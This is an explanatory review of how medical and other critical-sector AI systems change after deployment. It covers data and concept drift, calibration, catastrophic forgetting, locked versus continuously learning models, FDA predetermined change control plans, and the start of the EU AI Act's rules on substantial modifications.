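# Evaluating AI systems that keep changing after deployment in medicine and other critical sectors

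## How AI systems change after deployment, and what evaluating them over time means

Many AI systems in medicine, transport, finance and other critical sectors change after they go into service. Developers retrain some of them on newer data. Some update themselves from the cases they process, and others rely on a general-purpose model that another company maintains and can replace. Even an unchanged system can perform worse a year later because the people, machines and records around it have changed. Medical-device law, however, assumes that a maker can establish safety at one fixed moment and that performance then holds steady, as Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Diverging regulatory DNA in adaptive medical AI*. Evaluating a system over time means checking whether the findings from before its release are still true. Most of the evidence comes from medicine, whose regulators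 have worked on the problem longest.

### One hospital model over one year

Ötles, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, followed a model at University of Michigan Health, a hospital with over 1,000 beds. Each day the model estimates how likely an inpatient is to develop *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut infection that spreads in hospitals. The team trained it on 175,934 hospital stays from 2013 to 2017 and checked it on 25,341 stays between July 2019 and June 2020. They then ran it live for the following year, on 26,864 stays with 188 infections. It was a research model without a regulator's approval, and clinicians never saw its scores. The team stored the scores and compared them with patients' outcomes. Engineers call this shadow deployment.

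The usual measure of such a model's performance is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops the infection has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The model's AUROC fell from 0.778 to 0.767, a difference well within statistical noise, so by this measure its performance stayed roughly the same through a pandemic year.

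The Brier score changed more, rising from 0.163 to 0.189, a larger increase than chance would explain. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for infected, 0 for not), so lower is better. Among patients above a fixed alarm threshold, the share who really had the infection fell from 3.6% to 2.6%. Ötles and colleagues describe the model's probabilities as fairly accurate in both years, which seems generous. Fewer than one patient in a hundred became infected, and a model that gave everybody the same 0.6% risk would have had a Brier score of about 0.006. A score of 0.163 implies typical predictions near 0.4, and the predictions rose further in the second year. The score is this high partly because the evaluation used each patient's highest prediction during the stay, but the predictions were still usable only for ranking patients, not as literal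 probabilities.

To find where the losses came from, the team extracted the 2020–21 patients' data a second time, from the research database used in the earlier check. That database receives records later and with more cleaning than the near-real-time feeds the live model used. Comparing the two years within the database isolates the effect of time, and comparing the two extractions of the same year isolates the effect of the feed. The re-extracted year had an AUROC of 0.783, slightly better than the year before, so the small loss in ranking came entirely from the feed. Most of the rise in the Brier score came with time (about 0.023), and 0.003 came from the feed. The live pipeline also failed on 10 of 356 days. Of the 46 patients whose live and re-extracted scores differed greatly, 41 had many such failed days during their stay.

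### What can change

Nobody altered the Michigan model during that year. It was a locked model, meaning its parameters (the numbers learned during training) would stay fixed until someone released a new version.

Each version of a periodically updated model has new parameters, and a person decides when to release it. Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a scarring lung disease, works this way. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the software's maker retrained it, tested it on patients not in the training data, and compared the new version with the old one in subgroups of patients before releasing it.

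A continuously learning model changes its own parameters as it receives data, and no human approves each change. Researchers already run such algorithms in digital health studies, where the software chooses interventions for participants and adjusts its choices during the study. *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (2025) warns that failures in these systems can "propagate rapidly and silently". It recommends having a fallback method ready and logging every input, output and error with a time stamp, so that researchers can later reconstruct what the algorithm did. The boundary between these kinds of model is less clear in practice, and Lee and colleagues describe developers who cannot tell whether routine recalibration counts as maintenance or as a modification that a regulator should review.

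Change can also come from a supplier. Suppose a company sells hospitals a tool for summarising patient notes, built on another firm's foundation model (a large general-purpose model). If that firm swaps in a newer version, the tool's summaries change even though its own code stays the same, and the hospital may find out only by noticing a difference in the summaries. Australia's Therapeutic Goods Administration writes in *Clarifying and strengthening the regulation of Medical Device Software including Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that adaptive and generative devices can alter their function "with or without direct manufacturer oversight", and that it may be hard to identify when a significant change has happened. Participants in the agency's consultation asked for more openness about updates and new versions so that they could judge whether a product's outputs were likely to change.

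A system's behaviour can change even when its parameters are fixed. A system with stored memory keeps notes on earlier cases or corrections and reads them again later, so its answers can shift. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* (Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues, 2026) mentions AI agents that look things up in databases such as PubMed, an index of medical papers. Other people keep updating these databases, so the agents' answers can shift too. Such a system might still count as locked, since the retrieved text is part of its input, but a doctor who enters the same case in March and in June can get two different answers.

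The way people use a tool can also change after deployment. The TGA heard that some clinicians check a tool's outputs carefully during a brief trial and less carefully afterwards, and that people often use AI products for purposes beyond the original one. Even if a tool's error rate stays the same, its errors can do much more harm once staff stop checking for them.

### Drift

The standard way to describe changes in a system's setting uses two probabilities. X stands for the inputs, such as age, blood tests and past admissions, and Y for the outcome. P(X) describes how common each combination of inputs is. P(Y|X), which a risk model tries to estimate, is the probability of the outcome for a patient with given inputs. Data drift is a change in P(X), and concept drift is a change in P(Y|X).

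Data drift has affected a risk score used for more than five million US veterans. The Veterans Health Administration's Care Assessment Needs score estimates a patient's chance of entering hospital or dying within 90 days. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) reports that the inputs for telehealth use, office visits and hospital stays shifted markedly around the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, while those for diagnoses and prescriptions changed little.

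Sepsis, the body's life-threatening reaction to infection, illustrates concept drift. *Machine Learning on the Pediatric Intensive Care (PIC) Database* notes that experts published a new definition in 2016 and new criteria for children in 2024. A child with the same temperature, pulse and blood results may count as septic under one definition but not another, so a model that learned the old one now predicts something slightly different from what doctors mean by sepsis. A better treatment has a similar effect. If a new drug halves deaths among patients with certain readings, a model trained before the drug was introduced predicts twice their actual risk of death.

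The two kinds of drift call for different evidence. Data drift can be detected from the inputs alone, and it may be harmless, because if a model's estimates are right for every type of patient, they stay right when the mix of patients changes. It becomes a problem when the new mix contains many patients of a type that was rare in training. Concept drift makes the estimates wrong even when the inputs look the same as before, and confirming it requires knowing the outcomes. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, therefore want developers to use separate statistical tests for whether the data have changed and whether performance has got worse. The veterans' score supports this. Kolla and colleagues had linked some of its inputs to the drift because they had shifted most or weighed most in the score,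 but when they rebuilt the score without those inputs, its performance declined by no less.

Faults in recording data can look like drift. The Michigan feed gave values that differed from those in the research database for the same patients on the same days. *Validation is not enough*, a long-term study of several clinical AI systems in use, found that worsening predicted probabilities were more closely associated with missing inputs, late data and changes in which inputs were available than with changes in the patient population. The Michigan results only partly match this finding, because the feed hurt the ranking, while the probabilities worsened mainly with time, a category that Ötles and colleagues use to cover both new patients and new ways of working.

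### Sensitivity, calibration and the wait for outcomes

Sensitivity is the share of people with the outcome whom the model flags. When the Veterans Health Administration's score flags the top tenth of patients, it catches about half of those who go on to enter hospital or die within 90 days (50.2% for the scores of late 2019). Only about 16 in 100 of the patients it flags have either outcome. Lowering the cut-off raises sensitivity but also produces more false alarms, so a change in sensitivity means little unless the number of false alarms is also reported.

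Calibration is agreement between predicted and observed frequencies. Among patients with a predicted risk of 20%, about 20% should have the outcome, and likewise at every other level of risk. Calibration is separate from ranking. If a fault halved every predicted risk, the order of the patients, and therefore the AUROC, would not change. But a hospital that treats everyone above 20% would miss the patients whose correct risk is between 20% and 40%.

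Calibration seems to fail before ranking does. In *Validation is not enough*, it worsened earlier and further, while the AUROC stayed acceptable for long periods, so a hospital that tracks only the AUROC would get no warning. *Validation, Calibration and Transparency, More than Accuracy* explains, in its appraisal of AI for antibiotic-resistant infections, that a poorly calibrated model can still rank patients for review, or run at a fixed cut-off whose sensitivity and specificity have been established on outside data. However, it cannot support a rule that treats a predicted 0.3 as a 30% risk.

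All of these measures depend on outcome labels, the true results against which people check predictions, and these labels arrive late. Labels for the veterans' score take 90 days, so Kolla and colleagues had to compare each December's scores with what had happened by March. With a locked model, this delay means people discover a problem roughly three months after it begins. The delay would matter more for a model that updated itself every week, because the labels would apply to a version about a dozen updates old. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of ways to detect and correct decline, lists missing or delayed labels first among the open problems. Labels can also be misleading when a warning prompts treatment that prevents the predicted event, which is one form of feedback loop.

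### Forgetting

Retraining is the natural response to drift, but unlike locking a model, it risks catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old skills when a model trains on new data. A neural network stores what it has learned across a shared set of parameters. Training on new cases adjusts those parameters to reduce the error on those cases. If none of them involves a rare tumour, training does not penalise changes that ruin the model's detection of rare tumours. Al-Horani and Tadesse (2026), in *Continuous assurance for AI-driven clinical decision support systems*, use this example of an imaging model that loses rare tumour patterns after retraining.

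Testing the new version on last month's patients would probably not reveal the loss, because few of them had the rare tumour. To catch it, testers have to keep a collection of old and unusual cases and run every version on them. Engineers also have to decide how often to retrain, since a model becomes unstable if retrained too often and falls behind its setting if retrained too seldom. They call this trade-off the stability-plasticity dilemma.

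### What evaluation over time can ask

A single test before release measures only how well one version performed on a particular group of patients at a particular time. Periodic re-testing repeats the test on recent patients to check whether the earlier result still holds. This works when change is slow, but a model that starts failing in the second month of a yearly cycle will keep failing for ten more months until the next test.

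Continuous monitoring is meant to detect problems as they happen. *Application of artificial intelligence in hepatology* divides checks after deployment into system integrity, predictive performance and clinical impact. Integrity checks are quick because they need no outcome labels, and staff could have spotted Michigan's failed feed on the day it failed. Performance checks have to wait for enough outcomes. The Michigan hospital had about 16 infections a month, too few for a reliable monthly AUROC.

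Monitoring also requires deciding in advance how much decline should trigger a review. Al-Horani and Tadesse propose one whenever the AUROC falls by more than 5% or the Brier score rises by more than 15%, and they tell hospitals to adjust these limits to their own patients and tolerance for risk. After a year in use, the Michigan model would have narrowly triggered a review because its Brier score had risen by about 16%, but a hospital watching only the AUROC, which had fallen by 1.4%, would have seen no need for one. Most makers have apparently not chosen a measure to watch. Dolin and colleagues cite a review that found a plan for surveillance after deployment in only 9% of the AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

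Outcome evaluation measures whether patients are better off because of the system. Even accurate predictions may not help patients, because staff may ignore them, have no useful treatment to offer, or already know what the system predicts. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) describes health outcomes as the long-term ideal for monitoring, but says that tracking them is difficult because different organisations store their data separately. Studies of outcomes are very scarce. According to HealthDay's *Huge Gap Exists Between Regulatory Authorization, Clinical Validation of AI Medical Devices* (2026), researchers searched trial registries and journals for all 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had cleared by early December 2025, and found evaluations of clinical effectiveness for only three.

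Safety concerns whether a system causes unacceptable harm, and efficacy concerns whether it delivers the benefit its makers intend. The Michigan model, for example, was entirely safe during its shadow year but benefited nobody. *Towards a framework for evaluating the safety, acceptability and efficacy of AI* (2021) treats the two separately and asks whether a product on the market has a date for revalidation and a plan for removal if it fails. A model that gradually misses more cases first loses efficacy, then becomes dangerous once staff have stopped looking for those cases themselves. Accident-reporting systems are poorly suited to catching this. *AEGIS*, a proposal for supervising medical AI after sale, points out that the FDA's adverse event database cannot capture gradual decline because it is not a reportable event.

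### How common continuous learning is

Almost no authorised medical devices use continuously learning models. The FDA had authorised more than 1,500 AI devices by June 2026, and *AEGIS* describes devices on the market as generally locked. According to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*, China's regulator does not allow devices to keep learning in use and requires identical inputs to produce identical results. *A decade of review in global regulation and research of artificial intelligence* notes that Japan's regulator also tends to approve locked versions. In the European Union, independent organisations called notified bodies assess most medical software. Two of their associations, Team-NB and IG-NB, do not regard devices that keep learning in use as "certifiable" unless the maker keeps them within the limits of the original validation (*Artificial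 Intelligence in Medical Devices*, 2024). Freyer and colleagues add that European makers often sell a static model because of the cost and paperwork of the new assessment that an update may trigger.

Even planned updates are unusual. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, found that 43 of the 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 (5.4%) had the FDA's advance permission for specified later changes, as Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. Having such a plan does not make a device a continuous learner. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* describes the plans as "not blanket permission for autonomous learning". Fibresolve, for example, has a plan but is locked between releases.

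The usual problem in medicine is a locked or occasionally updated model in a setting that keeps changing, so evidence about models that learn continuously has to come mostly from research systems and simulations. Regulators and researchers disagree about how to respond. Some think makers should freeze the model and seek new approval for every change. Others would let regulators approve planned changes in advance, through a predetermined change control plan, so that makers can carry them out without a new application. A third group would require less proof before release and evaluate the system continuously while people use it.

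## The case for freezing the model and re-approving every change

Under the strictest approach, a maker finishes training the model and fixes its parameters before release. A regulator or notified body examines that version, and hospitals use it unchanged. To improve the model, the maker trains a new version on its own computers and applies for approval again. The maker can use hospital data to train the new version, but the copy running in hospitals does not change in response to the data it processes.

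### What a fixed version allows

Locking a model makes its test results repeatable. If a version finds 90 of the 100 cancers in a stored set of scans, anyone who runs that version on the same scans will get 90 again.

Freezing the model also helps investigators after an accident. Suppose a hospital learns that its software missed a tumour eight months ago. With a locked model, investigators can load the old scan, reproduce the error and change the image bit by bit until they find what caused it. If the model has been learning ever since, they can learn little about the error from its output today. They can't count on retraining to restore the old version either, because training is partly random and the same data and code can produce a different model, as *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives* points out. A maker could avoid much of this problem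 by saving a copy of the model after every update. Makers of both locked and changing models would also have to save the inputs, since the Michigan hospital's live feed and its research database gave different values for the same patients.

Adding training data can make a model less accurate. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, cites research in which it sometimes lowered accuracy overall and sometimes for the worst-served group of patients. Even changing the order of the training examples can alter the model substantially. These effects are probably the best reason to test each new version before anyone relies on it, even if the process that produced it was sound.

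Freezing also keeps copies of a product alike. Copies of a continuously learning model diverge because each learns from its own hospital's patients and records. Hatherley and Sparrow (2022), in *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems*, warn that the same patient data could produce different outputs at different sites, so regulators would need to monitor every copy. If 200 hospitals each updated their copy weekly, there would be more than 10,000 versions a year. Federated learning, in which hospitals train a shared model without pooling their patients' records, could keep the copies identical. But the computing equipment and common data formats it requires may be too expensive for many hospitals, and the shared model would still change over time. Identical copies also have a drawback, since a hospital with unusual patients might do better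 with a model tuned to them.

Doctors learn through experience when to trust a tool, and an update can make that experience misleading. Hatherley cites a 2019 finding by Bansal and colleagues that the accuracy of people working with software dropped sharply after updates and recovered only as users got to know the new version. Freezing makes these disruptions rarer and lets hospitals prepare for them. Each one may be bigger, though, because a yearly release can combine many changes.

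Clinical trials are another reason to keep the product fixed. A trial can take years, and its results apply to the version the participants received. If the software learned throughout, the results would average over many versions, and later patients would get a version that nobody had tried. *Federated learning, ethics, and the double black box problem in medical AI* (2025) relays an argument that continually learning medical AI may have to count as clinical research and be regulated accordingly.

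Even with re-approval, the approved product can differ from the version tested in a trial. Transpara, from the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical, helps radiologists find breast cancer. When the company applied for clearance of version 1.5.0, its main study of radiologists using the software had tested version 1.3.0, according to Innolitics, which publishes digests of FDA filings. The company tested the new version's accuracy without radiologists and assumed that the benefit to them carried over. That assumption may well have been right, but the study of radiologists was already out of date when version 1.5.0 was cleared. Anyone reading the filing can still see which version the study tested.

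The last argument is about responsibility. With a frozen model, someone at the company approved each release on a known date, after known tests, and a court can ask why. When a model updates itself, a harmful change may come from thousands of records entered by people who had no intention of teaching it anything. Hatherley and Sparrow also imagine doctors deliberately steering the system through what they enter, much as people try to manage their Spotify recommendations. They add that an attack on a locked model can affect only individual outputs, whereas poisoned data could corrupt every later use of a model that learns. The maker would still be responsible for selling a self-updating product, but it would be much harder to work out which act caused the harm.

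### A law for finished products

Regulators designed their rules for products such as drugs, which do not change after approval. In the United States, a manufacturer applies to the FDA before first selling a device, then has to judge whether each later change needs a new application. For software, FDA guidance recommends a new application when a change creates or alters a risk of significant harm, changes the safeguards against such harm, or significantly affects the device's clinical function or performance. In *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications*, a 2019 discussion paper about medical software that uses AI, the FDA expected retraining on new data to fall under these rules and admitted that traditional device regulation "was not designed for adaptive AI/ML technologies". One FDA product category, quoted in RegDataLab's *510(k) K240793*, covers image-processing software with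 "nonadaptive machine learning algorithms".

European law requires software to ensure "repeatability". Hogan Lovells' *Conformity assessment of continuously learning AI-based medical devices in the EU* observes that if this means identical outputs under identical conditions, no learning system can comply. The law firm adds that notified bodies tend to be strict partly because European case law has increased their liability risk. Team-NB and IG-NB say in a questionnaire that learning that changes a device's performance beyond a threshold may be a significant change, which requires a new assessment before the altered device goes on the market. Team-NB (2026) still listed the questionnaire as active on 30 June 2026.

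Many makers switch off a system's ability to learn when they release it, to avoid needing a new FDA approval, according to *Who moved my scan?* (Raz, Inbar and colleagues, 2025). *Data-driven medical devices and the EU MDR* (Atmaca, Ul Islam and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar incentive in Europe, where the device regulation has no explicit procedure for approving or monitoring self-learning models. Nearly all medical AI is locked, perhaps mainly because locking is the easiest way to get a product approved, so how common it is provides only weak evidence that locking is safer.

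Even strict regulators do not require a new application for every change. In China, a maker normally has to apply again if it changes the algorithm itself. If it only retrains the model on new data, it has to apply only when performance differs from the last registered version by a statistically significant amount, and it handles smaller changes under its own quality system. As a side effect, a maker that tests on more cases is more likely to have to apply, even for an improvement, because statistical significance depends on the size of the test. If retraining raises sensitivity from 90% to 92%, the difference is not significant when each version is tested on a separate set of 500 cancers, but it is significant with 5,000 cancers each.

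### Periodic updates after a full evaluation

Kelly, Karthikesalingam and colleagues (2019), in *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence*, preferred that products able to learn continuously instead receive periodic updates of the whole system, each following a full evaluation of its clinical significance, because continuous updates "may result in drift". They seem to use "drift" to mean that the model's behaviour moves away from what was tested, not that its patients change.

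All five authors worked at Google Health or DeepMind, which would have gained commercially from faster updates, so their caution deserves some weight. But the recommendation takes up one sentence of a broad review, and they offer no experiment comparing the two kinds of updating. They also expect that complex tasks, such as predictions from health records, will need some training at each site, which is hard to combine with one update for everybody. A more useful suggestion is that each healthcare provider keep its own test set, representative of its patients and inaccessible to developers. A hospital could then check every new version before switching to it.

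Freezing the model and re-approving changes still has supporters. The *Cardiovascular Sciences Research Consortium Think Tank*, a 2025 report on monitoring heart safety in drug trials, would let a device learn in a low-risk setting with feedback from people. Once the device has learned enough, the maker should freeze the model until the next scheduled version. The report also supports the FDA's predetermined change control plans, so it favors freezing the model between versions more than requiring a new application for each one. *AI-enabled cardiovascular devices* (2026) takes a similar position. It says locked models are more clearly reproducible and easier for regulators to interpret, but it calls the plans a pragmatic compromise. The strongest supporters of full re-approval in 2026 are China's regulator and, for devices that learn in use, Europe's notified bodies.

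### One change from start to finish

A company might sell software that looks for cancer in mammograms from one manufacturer's machines, then find its customers buying another manufacturer's machines, whose images have slightly different contrast and noise. DeepHealth faced a similar situation with its SmartMammo Dx algorithm. The FDA cleared it for Hologic machines in 2022, and the company later obtained an expanded clearance for a GE HealthCare system, as the radiology news site AuntMinnie reports in *FDA clears DeepHealth SmartMammo AI algorithm*.

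The company first collects images from the new machines, along with each patient's outcome. For suspected cancers, the outcome is the biopsy result. For women who seem healthy, the company needs a later examination to confirm that the first one missed nothing, and waiting for those may well be the slowest part of the process. It then sets some patients aside for testing, retrains the model on the others' images and its older ones, and freezes the result.

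Validation has to cover the old machines as well as the new ones, because retraining may have made the model worse at tasks it could already do. Innolitics reports that ScreenPoint used 10,690 past examinations to show that Transpara 1.7.2 was non-inferior to a device already on the market, meaning that it was no worse by more than a margin fixed in advance. The tests for version 2.1.0 included comparisons by age, ethnicity, breast density, lesion size and machine manufacturer, and Innolitics notes that performance held up in all of them. The company also tested that version's new function, which compares a scan with up to three earlier ones, on 5,724 examinations that included 643 cancers.

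The company then applies and waits for a decision. The FDA reviewed Transpara 1.7.2 in 86 days, from 9 May to 3 August (FDA, 2022), and version 2.1.0 in 153 days, from 25 June to 25 November (FDA, 2024). The image-processing product that RegDataLab describes took 269 days. Three cases are too few to establish a typical time, and these figures exclude the months of work before an application. During the review, hospitals keep the old version, which has no clearance for the new machines. A company that retrained its model every month would have about five newer versions ready by the end of a 153-day review.

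Once the FDA agrees, the company releases the new version with its own version number and tells users what has changed. Hospitals install it, ideally after testing it on their own scans, and keep the old version in case they need to switch back.

### Left behind by a changing world

The main objection is that a frozen model stays the same while its patients, machines and treatments change, and some locked models measurably decline. *A decade of review in global regulation and research of artificial intelligence* argues that the lengthy process of reapplying for approval hinders timely corrections. Lee and colleagues credit Europe's strict checks before sale with predictability and public trust, but see a greater risk that outdated models stay in clinical use. In 2019, FDA commissioner Scott Gottlieb suggested that relying on makers' periodic modifications might delay the benefits of software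 that learns, according to MedTech Dive.

Re-assessment may prevent some repairs. Raz and colleagues write that its financial and administrative demands "almost always" lead to systems going without retraining after deployment. Doctors instead adapt by learning where the tool is good enough and where its "factory settings" cause too many alarms. Raz and colleagues base their short perspective article on continuing fieldwork in hospitals, but they do not count abandoned updates or give the price of a re-approval application, so "almost always" is their impression and not a measured rate.

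The incentive they describe is plausible, though. An application costs the maker roughly the same whether the improvement helps all patients or 2% of them, while patients bear most of the harm from an uncorrected fault. A sensible company would save small repairs for the next big release and might never make the smallest ones. But re-approval does not prevent all improvement. ScreenPoint has brought at least four versions of Transpara to market, and it updated version 2.1 through further training and lessons from users worldwide, as AuntMinnie's *FDA clears latest version of Transpara breast AI software* reports. Successful companies in large markets can best afford re-approval, so ScreenPoint's record is weak evidence about smaller makers or tools for rare diseases.

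### Freezing without neglect

Defenders of freezing can reply that only the parameters have to stay fixed. The maker can still monitor the model, warn users about a fault, withdraw the product or replace it. In Hatherley's classification of updating methods, conventional updating involves minimal monitoring, and the maker fixes problems as they come up. In dynamic updating, the maker monitors performance continuously but still releases each update as a separate version. Continuous updating constantly feeds new data back into the model. A frozen model is compatible with dynamic updating, which is close to what Kelly and colleagues called for when they recommended careful measurement of performance over time alongside periodic retraining.

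The law can also push makers to re-examine their models. European device certificates expire after five years, so even an unchanged product comes up for review. Five years is a long time for a model whose inputs can shift within weeks, as happened with the US veterans' risk score during the pandemic. Taylor (2026) reports in *Notified bodies propose changes to Commission plan for risk-adaptive device surveillance* that the European Commission wants to replace the fixed limit with periodic reviews in proportion to risk. Lee and colleagues add that the EU's revised Product Liability Directive expands makers' duties to update their products and lets courts presume a defect when a maker cannot show that it properly monitored its product after sale. Leaving an outdated model in place could then cost a maker more than applying to replace it.

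The reply works only if makers monitor their products, and few seem to have a plan to do so. Monitoring also does not shorten the wait for approval. If a maker discovers in March that its model misses cancers on a new type of scanner, and has a tested repair ready in April, a review as long as Transpara 2.1.0's would delay the repair until September. In the meantime, hospitals can stop using the software on those scanners or have a second radiologist read the scans. Both options are safe enough where staff are available, but neither may be realistic in a hospital that bought the software because it was short of radiologists.

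## The case for approving planned changes in advance

Re-approval requires a company to ask permission after it has already built and tested an improvement. With a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), the company's initial application for the device describes the changes it expects to make and the tests each new version will have to pass. If the regulator agrees, the company can later make those changes and release the versions that pass, without applying again.

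The usual argument for these plans is speed, since planned updates skip the wait for a review. The AI devices that the FDA cleared in 2025 took a median of 142 days, according to Innolitics. A second and perhaps better argument is that a plan commits the company to a pass mark before it has any results. Under re-approval, the company can design its study after building the new version and favour the measures on which that version does well.

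### From a discussion paper to a statute

The FDA introduced the term "predetermined change control plan" in its 2019 discussion paper and developed the idea in an action plan in January 2021. Congress gave these plans a firm legal basis in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under that section, a change that would normally require a new application does not need one if it is consistent with a plan that the FDA has approved or cleared. The section covers every kind of device, with or without AI. It also lets the FDA set performance requirements for the changed device, specify what the labelling must explain, and require notice if the device does not work as the plan intended.

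The FDA published draft guidance on AI devices in April 2023 and the final version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), on 4 December 2024. The guidance is not binding, and manufacturers do not have to have a plan. In the FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar for manufacturers, officials stressed that companies may still apply for each change separately.

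The current version of the guidance is the FDA's August 2025 reissue, which has the same title. The changes seem to have been political. The agency removed references to the Biden administration's AI policy, according to *RA/QA News Roll*, a private company's newsletter (The FDA Group, 2025). These presumably included a passage calling the FDA's advice consistent with the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, and a footnote recommending that makers consider the characteristics listed there, such as religion, disability and veteran status, when checking whether their data represent their patients. The procedure apparently stayed the same. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, by two lawyers (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025), describes the same three-part plan in the new version, and makers still have to assess the risk of bias.

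### What goes into a plan

The first part is the description of modifications. The FDA recommends a limited number of specific changes, each of which the maker can test. It considers three types suitable:

- better measured performance, from retraining on more data of the same kind;
- new inputs, such as images from another manufacturer's scanner;
- better performance in a particular group of patients within the population the device already serves.

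All of them must keep the device within its intended use.

For each change, the modification protocol sets out how the maker will collect and label data, retrain and test the model, release the new version, and inform users. The FDA suggests a table that links every change to its methods, so that reviewers can spot a change without a test. The maker has to compare each new version with both the original and the most recent one, which offers some protection against gradual decline over many updates.

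In the impact assessment, the maker weighs the benefits and risks of each change, then considers how the changes affect one another and what their combined effect is. The combined effect matters because a model could pass one test after being retrained for children and another after the maker adds a new scanner, but still do badly on children scanned with it.

The maker records each update in its quality system, the set of procedures and files that every device company must keep. When it next applies to the FDA for some other reason, it summarises the updates, but the agency does not intend to reassess whether they were adequate. In effect, the FDA reviews the method for making updates and trusts the company to apply it properly. A company that releases a significant change outside its plan without permission can face seizure of its products or a court injunction.

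Many US devices reach the market because their makers show that they are substantially equivalent to an older device. If the older device has an approved plan for future changes, the new device must be substantially equivalent to the version that existed before any of those changes. This prevents a competitor from relying on performance that the FDA has never examined.

For example, the FDA authorised a plan for changes to Fibresolve, the lung-disease software, together with the device. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the plan has two core parts, which go by older names: "pre-specifications" for the permitted changes and an "algorithm change protocol" for the method. The retrained version had to reach the same targets as the original for overall sensitivity and specificity (the share of people without the disease whom the software correctly clears).

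### Automatic and local changes

A plan has to state whether each change is manual or automatic. A manual change involves human input, review or a decision at some step. Software makes an automatic change by itself, which the FDA also calls continuous learning. The plan also has to state whether a change is global, meaning identical on every copy of the device, or local, meaning different from one hospital or patient to another. For a local change, the maker explains which local conditions justify it. In one of the agency's hypothetical examples, the maker of software that recommends ventilator settings retrains it for patients with a particular disorder and installs the new version only at the hospitals concerned.

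The FDA "will consider" plans that include automatic changes, though it recognises that they are more complex. It suggests that makers limit how far automatic updates can go, and advises them to discuss such plans with the agency before applying. An official confirmed in the FDA webinar that the guidance covers continuously learning models.

Guardrails help because a maker can test a narrow range of changes in advance. If the software can adjust only its alarm threshold, and only between a predicted risk of 15% and 25%, the maker can check that whole range before the device goes on sale. The maker cannot do this for a neural network whose millions of parameters can change without limit.

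For such a network, the software itself would have to do what a company's staff do under a manual plan: retrain a copy of the model, run it on a hidden test set, compare the results with the pass marks and install it only if it passed. But every pass or fail reveals a little about the hidden cases, and after hundreds of updates the process may favour versions that happen to suit that test set. The FDA asks makers who reuse test data how they will prevent this. The labelling also has to describe the version a hospital is using, including any local changes, and a new version of a device generally needs a new identification code. If copies kept diverging between hospitals, the maker would have to rewrite these descriptions constantly. The guidance permits continuous learning in principle, but its requirements suit occasional releases much better.

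### A worked plan for feeding-tube X-rays

Another of the FDA's hypothetical devices checks the placement of feeding tubes. A tube meant for the stomach can end up in the lung, so hospitals may check its position with a chest X-ray before they use it. The software moves suspicious X-rays up the radiologist's queue. Its maker wants to retrain it to catch more misplaced tubes and to work with more types of X-ray machine. The agency uses letters in place of numbers, so suppose the original version has a sensitivity of 85% and the plan aims for 90%.

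The company first collects new X-rays from several hospitals, including some with the new machines. It includes every eligible patient between two dates, so that nobody can pick the easy cases. Two radiologists independently judge each tube's position, and a third settles disagreements. None of them should see the software's output, because they might repeat its mistakes, which the test would then count as correct answers. The company's developers have no access to the test cases.

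The acceptance criteria have to allow for chance. Suppose the test set contains 600 misplaced tubes and the new version flags 540 of them. Its measured sensitivity is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 87% to 92%. The whole interval lies above 85%, so the improvement is probably real. If the version flagged 90 of only 100 misplaced tubes, its measured sensitivity would be the same, but the interval would run from about 83% to 94%. The version would then fail a rule requiring the lower end to exceed 85%.

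The plan also needs a limit on false alarms, because software that flagged every X-ray would have perfect sensitivity but be useless for sorting a queue. For the new machines, the company has to show that performance is statistically equivalent to performance on the old ones, meaning that any difference is smaller than a limit set beforehand. Finding no significant difference is not enough, since a very small test would rarely detect a real one.

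If the new version passes, the company releases it with updated labelling. The label states that the device has an authorised plan and explains what has changed, which data the company used, how well the current version performs and which machines it supports. It should not mention planned changes that the company has not yet made, because users might think the device already includes them.

If the version fails, the company records the failure and does not release that version. The one exception is that the company may test again if it finds that the cause had nothing to do with the plan, such as damaged image files. *Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025) lists this exception among the clarifications that the FDA made between the draft and the final guidance. The exception is reasonable, but the company investigates its own failure, and if it wants to release the update, it has a motive to find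 a cause unrelated to the plan.

Problems may also appear after release. The FDA asks whether the maker has criteria for rollback, meaning a return to the earlier version, and how it will track harmful events for each update. The company might promise to restore the old version if the share of X-rays flagged doubles within a month, which it can detect without waiting for outcomes. But the old version does not support the new machines, so after a rollback, hospitals that use them would have to sort X-rays from those machines without the software.

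Suppose the retrained model turns out to recognise collapsed lungs, which are visible on the same X-rays. Adding this function would fall outside the plan, which contains no test for it, so the company would need a new application. The FDA gives a similar example, in which a patient monitor becomes able to predict a patient's deterioration before it begins. Even for a change listed in its plan, the maker of the hypothetical ventilator software needs a new application if it has to use a different reference standard (the method for deciding the correct answer) from the one in its protocol.

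### The European Union's two sets of rules

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to undergo a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's safety requirements, before they go on the market. Most AI medical devices count as high-risk, and notified bodies are to carry out this check as part of their ordinary device assessment. Under Article 43(4), a "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment and that affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

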